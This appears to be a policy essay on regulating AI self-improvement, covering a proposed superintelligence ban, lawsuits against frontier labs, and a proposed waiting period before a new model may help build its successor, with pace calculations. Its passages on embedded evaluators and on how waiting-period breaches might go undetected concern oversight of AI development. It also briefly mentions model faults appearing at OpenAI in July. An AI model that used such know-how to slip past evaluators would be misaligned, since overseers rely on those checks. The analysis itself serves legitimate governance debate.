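The definition of superintelligence changed between the bill's announcement and its introduction. In Sanders and Casar's first summary, a system only had to match human performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day they announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI, Axios reported. If he was right, the ban arguably covered a product already on sale.

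By 23 September, the sponsors' summary described superintelligence as AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The ban would also cover a system able to destroy or disempower humanity.

The new wording is better but still doesn't specify which humans the system has to outperform. The leading models already beat most people on written tests in law, medicine and programming, but they don't yet beat the best specialists at everything, including model training. A prosecutor could therefore argue that an existing model is illegal, while its developer could argue that no model so far comes close. A criminal law with a 20-year sentence should define the standard, for instance by naming the tests and the level of human skill used for comparison.

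The second part of the definition has a different problem. No one has shown that an existing model could disempower humanity, and no safe test would prove that a model could.

The Standard adds that the bill would restrict systems that could help create superintelligence. Read broadly, this would cover any model that writes code for AI research, and so most assisted self-improvement. Casar described the bill more narrowly, saying it would immediately halt the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", which sounds like autonomous self-improvement. A company that uses AI for most of its coding but lets people choose the projects would break the law only under the broad reading.

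The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who endorse the bill, but also says it faces long odds. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that both versions were still in committee after the November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce this one. President Trump could also veto it, and one of his executive orders rules out mandatory licences for new models.

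### Other bills

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would set up a federal testing programme for advanced AI and bar developers from deploying systems unless they take part. Congress Docket gives the act's threshold as 10²⁶ operations, ten times that of the Sanders–Casar bill. The text on Congress.wiki defines deployment as giving people access to a system outside the developer's custody. A company that used a model only internally to build its successor would not be deploying it, so the requirement would not cover the use that matters most for self-improvement.

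The data-centre bill that Sanders introduced in March 2026 would require the Energy Department to publish a detailed report on each AI data centre every quarter, and would give the department powers of inspection and subpoena. Officials would learn where the chips were, which is the first thing Barnett wants governments to find out, but not necessarily what research the companies were doing with them.

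### The lawsuits

Opponents of AI development have also gone to court. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence. By the next day, no court had ruled on the complaint and no company had filed a response.

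The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the nonprofits argue the companies are creating a public nuisance, a harm to the public's health or enjoyment. Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

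These statements make it hard for the companies to call the danger imaginary, but admitting that a business is risky doesn't make it illegal. No statute forbids recursive self-improvement, so the nonprofits have to persuade a judge that an old law on nuisance and unfair business covers it. The harm that the July break-ins did to real organisations helps their case. Private plaintiffs under this law also have to show that they lost money or property themselves, which may be difficult for campaign groups. Even if the nonprofits won completely, the ruling would bind only the companies they sued.

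State governments can sue more easily because they don't have to show such a loss. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in November. In October, eight other states sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users. Hindustan Times reports that they want financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

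The eight states' request directly targets self-improvement, but nobody can yet guarantee meeting its condition. If a court read that condition strictly, the order would be an indefinite ban, like the review board's demand for a proof of safety. If the court accepted the company's own assurance, the order would change very little. Florida's request is easier to carry out because a court can check whether an outside overseer exists and has access to the work.

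## Waiting periods before AI systems may help build their successors

A waiting period is less demanding for a company than a ban or a required guarantee of alignment, because the company may still train and sell a new frontier model and only has to wait before using it to build the next one. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed putting such a rule into American law. By then, people worried about self-improvement had been arguing for half a year about what slowing down should mean.

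### From a pause to a speed limit

In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Scientific American reports that they loosely modeled this on arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading laboratories would have to take part, and they would need a credible way to show that they had slowed down.

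Many readers doubted that Anthropic meant its proposal. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) pointed out that the company would keep earning billions in revenue during a pause. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus calling the proposal "cost-free" rhetoric. He had a point in June, because the option depended on an agreement that didn't exist.

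In July, employees of leading AI companies titled their open letter "Pacing the Frontier", using "pacing" rather than "pause". Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, on the difference. For Eth, a pause is like stepping on a car's brakes, while pacing is like not attaching a rocket engine to the car, at least until somebody knows how to turn it off. Another commenter said they had no idea how to measure the speed limit.

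In his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei asked companies to admit outside evaluators and wanted those in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. His third step was to coordinate with authoritarian governments, if their compliance could be verified. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

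Others wanted a firmer limit that month. On 28 September a group of heads of state published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which asked for an international institution to govern AI. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, welcomed this on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, but also backed a call by the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, for countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers knew how to make it safe. Brakel also wanted governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China.

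Türk's limit and the 2025 statement's prohibition would each end when a condition was met, while Amodei's November rule ends on a set date. A date is much easier to enforce, but it can arrive before anyone has learned what they needed to know.

### The November proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and safety standards that rise with a model's abilities. The law would apply only to companies with models at or near the frontier.

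The speed limit is the part that contains the waiting period. It would work like this:

1. A company finishes a frontier model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones.
2. For 60 to 90 days, the company may not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable.
3. Security and safety work can continue under narrow exceptions.
4. The responsible government agency can extend the wait, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the extension could be significant.
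5. When the wait ends, the company can use the model to help build its successor.

People would use the waiting period to study the new model before it influences the next one. Amodei wants to prevent autonomous self-improvement, which he calls full recursive self-improvement. He thinks today's models aren't capable of it but may be soon.

The other four parts determine how much the wait achieves. Companies would have to assess a model's risks when they begin to train it and when they begin to use it internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Government testers or licensed outsiders would examine it, and officials could block its release, its training or its internal use. Without that power, if a tester found a serious fault on day 50, officials could not stop the company from proceeding on day 90.

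Embedded evaluators are independent specialists who would monitor the company from inside, with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei models them on bank supervision, in which a regulator's staff work alongside the bank's. In September, Anthropic committed to having such evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. An evaluator who can read internal messages and see what is running on the company's computers is the person most likely to notice a new model doing research it shouldn't.

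### Anthropic's 14 days and six weeks

Anthropic is trying a shorter version of the rule on itself. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve the capabilities of future ones. The restriction doesn't apply to security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared the model for internal use (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Amodei may lengthen the wait later, but Anthropic could also drop it, since he describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*).

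The company has separately delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The delay is at least six weeks, and Amodei says he will extend it if security and alignment haven't improved enough. He also says no incident prompted it. Meanwhile, Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety projects and building restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for part of the lost time.

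Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay is a better answer to Marcus than anything Anthropic offered in June, but nobody outside the company decides whether January's safeguards are good enough.

### What a wait does to the pace

Suppose that nobody can start building a generation of models until the wait for the last one is over. If building takes b days and the wait lasts w days, the number of generations in a year is

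365 / (b + w)

| Time to build | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 75 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 75 days | 4.9 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 150 days | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

A fixed waiting period slows a fast process more than a slow one. A 75-day wait would cut 12 generations of AI systems a year to 3.5, but would cut 2.4 generations a year only to 1.6. Even if building each system took no time, the wait would limit development to about five generations a year.

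The earlier model of compounding shows the same pattern. With r = 2, the first five doublings of capability take about 34 months and the next five take six. If every doubling needed one new generation and a 75-day wait, the first five would take 46 months and the next five about 18. The waits add about a year to each set of five, but the added year matters far more in the second set, because that is when human reviewers have the least time.

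All these figures overstate the effect, because people keep working on the next generation during the wait, as do models that have already completed their own waiting periods. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) quotes John Thickstun of Cornell University, who notes that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

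Let s be how many times as fast research goes with the new model as without it. If building takes longer than the wait, the time that the wait really costs is

w × (1 − 1/s)

If the new model would make research 1.25 times as fast, a 75-day wait delays its successor by 15 days. A generation that takes 150 days to build would take 165, which gives 2.2 generations a year, compared with 2.4 without a wait and 1.6 if research stopped during the wait. If the new model would double the speed of research, the delay is 37.5 days. Anthropic's 14-day rule would cause a delay of less than three days at 1.25 times the speed and seven days at double the speed.

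Even this may be too high. Pretraining occupies a company's chips for weeks whether or not a new model is available to help, so the company could schedule the wait to coincide with pretraining. The company can also work on several models at once. A company that did both might produce new models as often as before, but every model that helped build them would be at least 75 days old.

So the rule would do little to slow assisted self-improvement at its present speed. It is better seen as a precaution against a much faster loop, in which each new model is a far better researcher than the last and holding it back would slow research a lot.

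### Control rods and drug trials

Amodei's comparison of the wait to the control rods in a nuclear reactor is slightly off. Control rods absorb neutrons, so each fission causes fewer others. A waiting period delays each generation's contribution to the next but mostly doesn't reduce it. In Burtsev's terms, a loop with a reproduction number well above 1 would probably stay above 1.

But reactors also depend on a delay. When uranium-235 splits, about 0.65 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, typically by several seconds. Operators keep the chain reaction dependent on these neutrons, so its power changes slowly enough to correct with control rods. The delay gives operators time to act, but they still have to move the rods.

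Medicine has a closer precedent. In 2006 doctors at a London hospital gave an experimental antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy volunteers about ten minutes apart. By the time the first man became seriously ill, the others had received it too, and all six ended up in intensive care. European regulators then advised researchers to wait long enough between the first volunteers to see how each one reacts.

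That kind of wait works because a severe reaction to a drug like TGN1412 appears quickly and any doctor can recognise it. A model's faults may stay hidden until somebody gives it the right tools or enough copies of itself to cooperate with, as happened at OpenAI in July. METR's study of Anthropic took 11 weeks, about as long as the proposed wait, and it was mainly about the speed of research rather than the safety of one model. Fourteen days would be enough to run a set of prepared tests, but hardly enough to investigate any unexpected results.

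### Which models would have to wait

The law would need a test for "significantly more capable". Suppose it used an index of test scores like Epoch AI's, on which the best models' scores rise about 14 points a year, and required a wait for any model that scored at least five points above the company's previous one. A company could then train three models, each four points better than the last, and make about ten months of progress without waiting. Lawmakers could prevent this by comparing each new model with the best one that has already completed a wait.

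Any single score is also open to dispute. On the day Amodei's essay came out, Altman and Brockman of OpenAI proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which would rise in steps as safety methods improve. They want to measure capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate it differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

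A company can also get better research out of a model it already has. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that an AI system's abilities increasingly come from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. If a company gave last year's model better tools and ran ten times as many copies, its research might speed up considerably, but there would be no new model to trigger a waiting period. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers as companies, rather than their individual models. Amodei's proposal combines the two approaches, since it singles out companies at the frontier but ties the start of the waiting period to a model.

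The rule needs to define when the waiting period starts. A half-trained model may already be good at research, so if the period starts when training ends, the rule should also forbid using the model for research before then.

### What counts as safety work

Because safety and capability research overlap, the exemption for safety research is the easiest part of the rule to interpret too broadly. Anthropic, for example, is revising its reinforcement learning tasks and pretraining data to improve alignment. A new model could help with both, but better tasks and cleaner data would probably also make the next model more capable.

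A waiting period could exempt particular jobs, whatever their purpose. During the wait, a new model could look for security holes, test other models and monitor agents, but could not work on the code, data or tasks that will train its successor. That restriction would delay some improvements in alignment by two or three months. If the exemption instead covered anything with a safety purpose, the company could classify most of its research as safety work.

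### Detecting a breach

Using a model internally leaves less evidence than selling it. A researcher might ask the new model why a training run is unstable and type the answer into the code by hand. The model might also write thousands of worked solutions that become training data, and a week later they would look like any other training data.

Evaluators could find large breaches of a waiting period. A model that runs hundreds of experiments uses a lot of computing power, and the company's systems normally record which model made each request. Anthropic built its restricted clusters to stop theft, but they would also help here, because a model that runs in only a few places is easier to watch. Nobody could catch every private question to a chatbot, but a few such questions would speed up research much less than large numbers of agents would.

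The evaluators need independence as well as access. In October Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill under which companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). An evaluator who wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. The embedded evaluators should work for the regulator, as bank supervisors do, if the comparison between them is to be useful.

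### Developers abroad

Because an American law can't make a Chinese company wait, Amodei wants to combine the law with export controls on chips, limits on remote access to data centres, better protection of model weights and action against distillation (The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026)). He also asked Congress to pass three bills that would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. In September he had called a worldwide agreement on the pace of development unlikely, and said that keeping the democracies' lead as large as possible was a key part of pacing (TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*).

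He estimates the lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months, which is longer than most independent measurements. A seven-month lead would last for fewer than three generations if each one lost the full 75 days and the Chinese developers kept up their pace. It would last for about 14 generations if each wait delayed developers by only 15 days in practice.

The rule therefore puts the companies it covers at little disadvantage against China while it barely slows them, but at a large one once it starts to restrain a fast loop of AI systems building their successors. By then, either chip controls would have to be slowing Chinese companies too, or Beijing would have to adopt a similar rule. A waiting period might be easier to agree on than a pause, since both sides could keep building, but verifying it would mean letting foreigners see what happens inside each company.

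### Reporting and thresholds

Governments know too little about automated research to set the length of a wait well. They lack figures on automation and computing power, and Sarma and colleagues at RAND found that leading companies also don't systematically report how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. According to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Apollo Research, which tests AI models, has called for government reports on how much of the research loop companies have automated.

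A measure of AI-generated ideas would be the most useful for a waiting period, because it comes closest to showing what a company gains by using its newest model. It's also the hardest to produce, since researchers and models work on ideas together. Computing power is much easier to measure, and an evaluator could use an unexplained jump in it during the waiting period to decide what to investigate.

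In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson asks instead how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. A rule based on configurations would take into account how a company has set up its research as well as how good its model is. A model that suggests code to an engineer might need no waiting period, while one that can start training runs without approval might have to wait longer than 90 days.

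The reports that Sarma and colleagues find missing are easier to require by law than a threshold like the one Jackson is looking for, because a government can demand a figure before anyone agrees on how much automation is dangerous. The threshold would determine what happens next, but officials couldn't apply it without the reports.

Those reports would need common definitions. Anthropic said in September that its model Claude leads 26 per cent of the company's model research and development. By "leads" it means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Another company could count the same work differently. Companies don't even agree on whether recursive self-improvement means any contribution by AI to the next model or only a fully autonomous contribution.

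### Critics who find the proposal too weak

The Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) 12 days before Amodei's second essay. In it, the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, asked Anthropic to "immediately stop the drive for RSI" and support a binding law that would make its competitors stop too. Amodei now supports a binding law, but one that would let the work continue after a wait.

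Representative Greg Casar responded to the essay by promoting his and Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. Common Dreams also quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who said that the waiting periods would still allow the industry to get "dangerously close to the line" and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. His criticism is sound for a wait of 60 to 90 days at today's pace, but it is less fair to the rest of the plan, since an agency that could extend the wait or block training could stop a great deal if it chose to.

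Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. They fear that companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. This is a problem for any rule under which the wait ends automatically unless officials find something wrong. The law could instead require the company to show what it had learned about the model before using it, though somebody would then have to decide how much evidence is enough.

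Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI liked the essay but had doubts about Anthropic. The October draft would have let a judge suspend a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It would also have overridden some state laws, whereas Amodei now wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" in October, but by the end of November he was using it as evidence that Anthropic wants to reach recursive self-improvement with as little oversight as possible. Congress could test this by writing the bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

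### Whether it protects the leaders

Critics object that Anthropic is asking for rules that suit it. When the company called for an option to pause in June, Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* asked what market leader wouldn't like its competitors to stop trying to catch up. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued in November that rules made for companies with many lawyers let those companies write them and keep newcomers out (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). He added that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it.

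The incumbency objection is weaker against a waiting period, which falls mainly on whichever company has just pulled ahead. A company that is catching up could go on using its older models while the leader's best one was still in its waiting period. The objection works well against a general pause, which would keep every company in its current position. It also has some force against audits and embedded evaluators, because these cost a small company a larger share of its budget.

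A waiting period would hurt a new company whose whole business is self-improvement, such as Jeff Clune's, more than it would hurt Anthropic, once the new company reached the frontier. The new company might have little to sell during the wait, while Anthropic could support itself with its existing products.

The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of capture for a different reason. He says companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the debate about AI is public. The essay was part of that public debate, but the October draft became public only through a leak.

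The wait would also slow useful work, though less than a pause would. A company could still sell the new model from the first day if it passed its tests, and biologists could use it to look for drugs. Only its successors would arrive later. A full 75-day delay would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.14 percentage points to be worthwhile, given the earlier assumptions about deaths from delay and a starting risk of 10 per cent. If using older models in the meantime limited the real delay to 15 days, a cut of 0.03 points would be enough.
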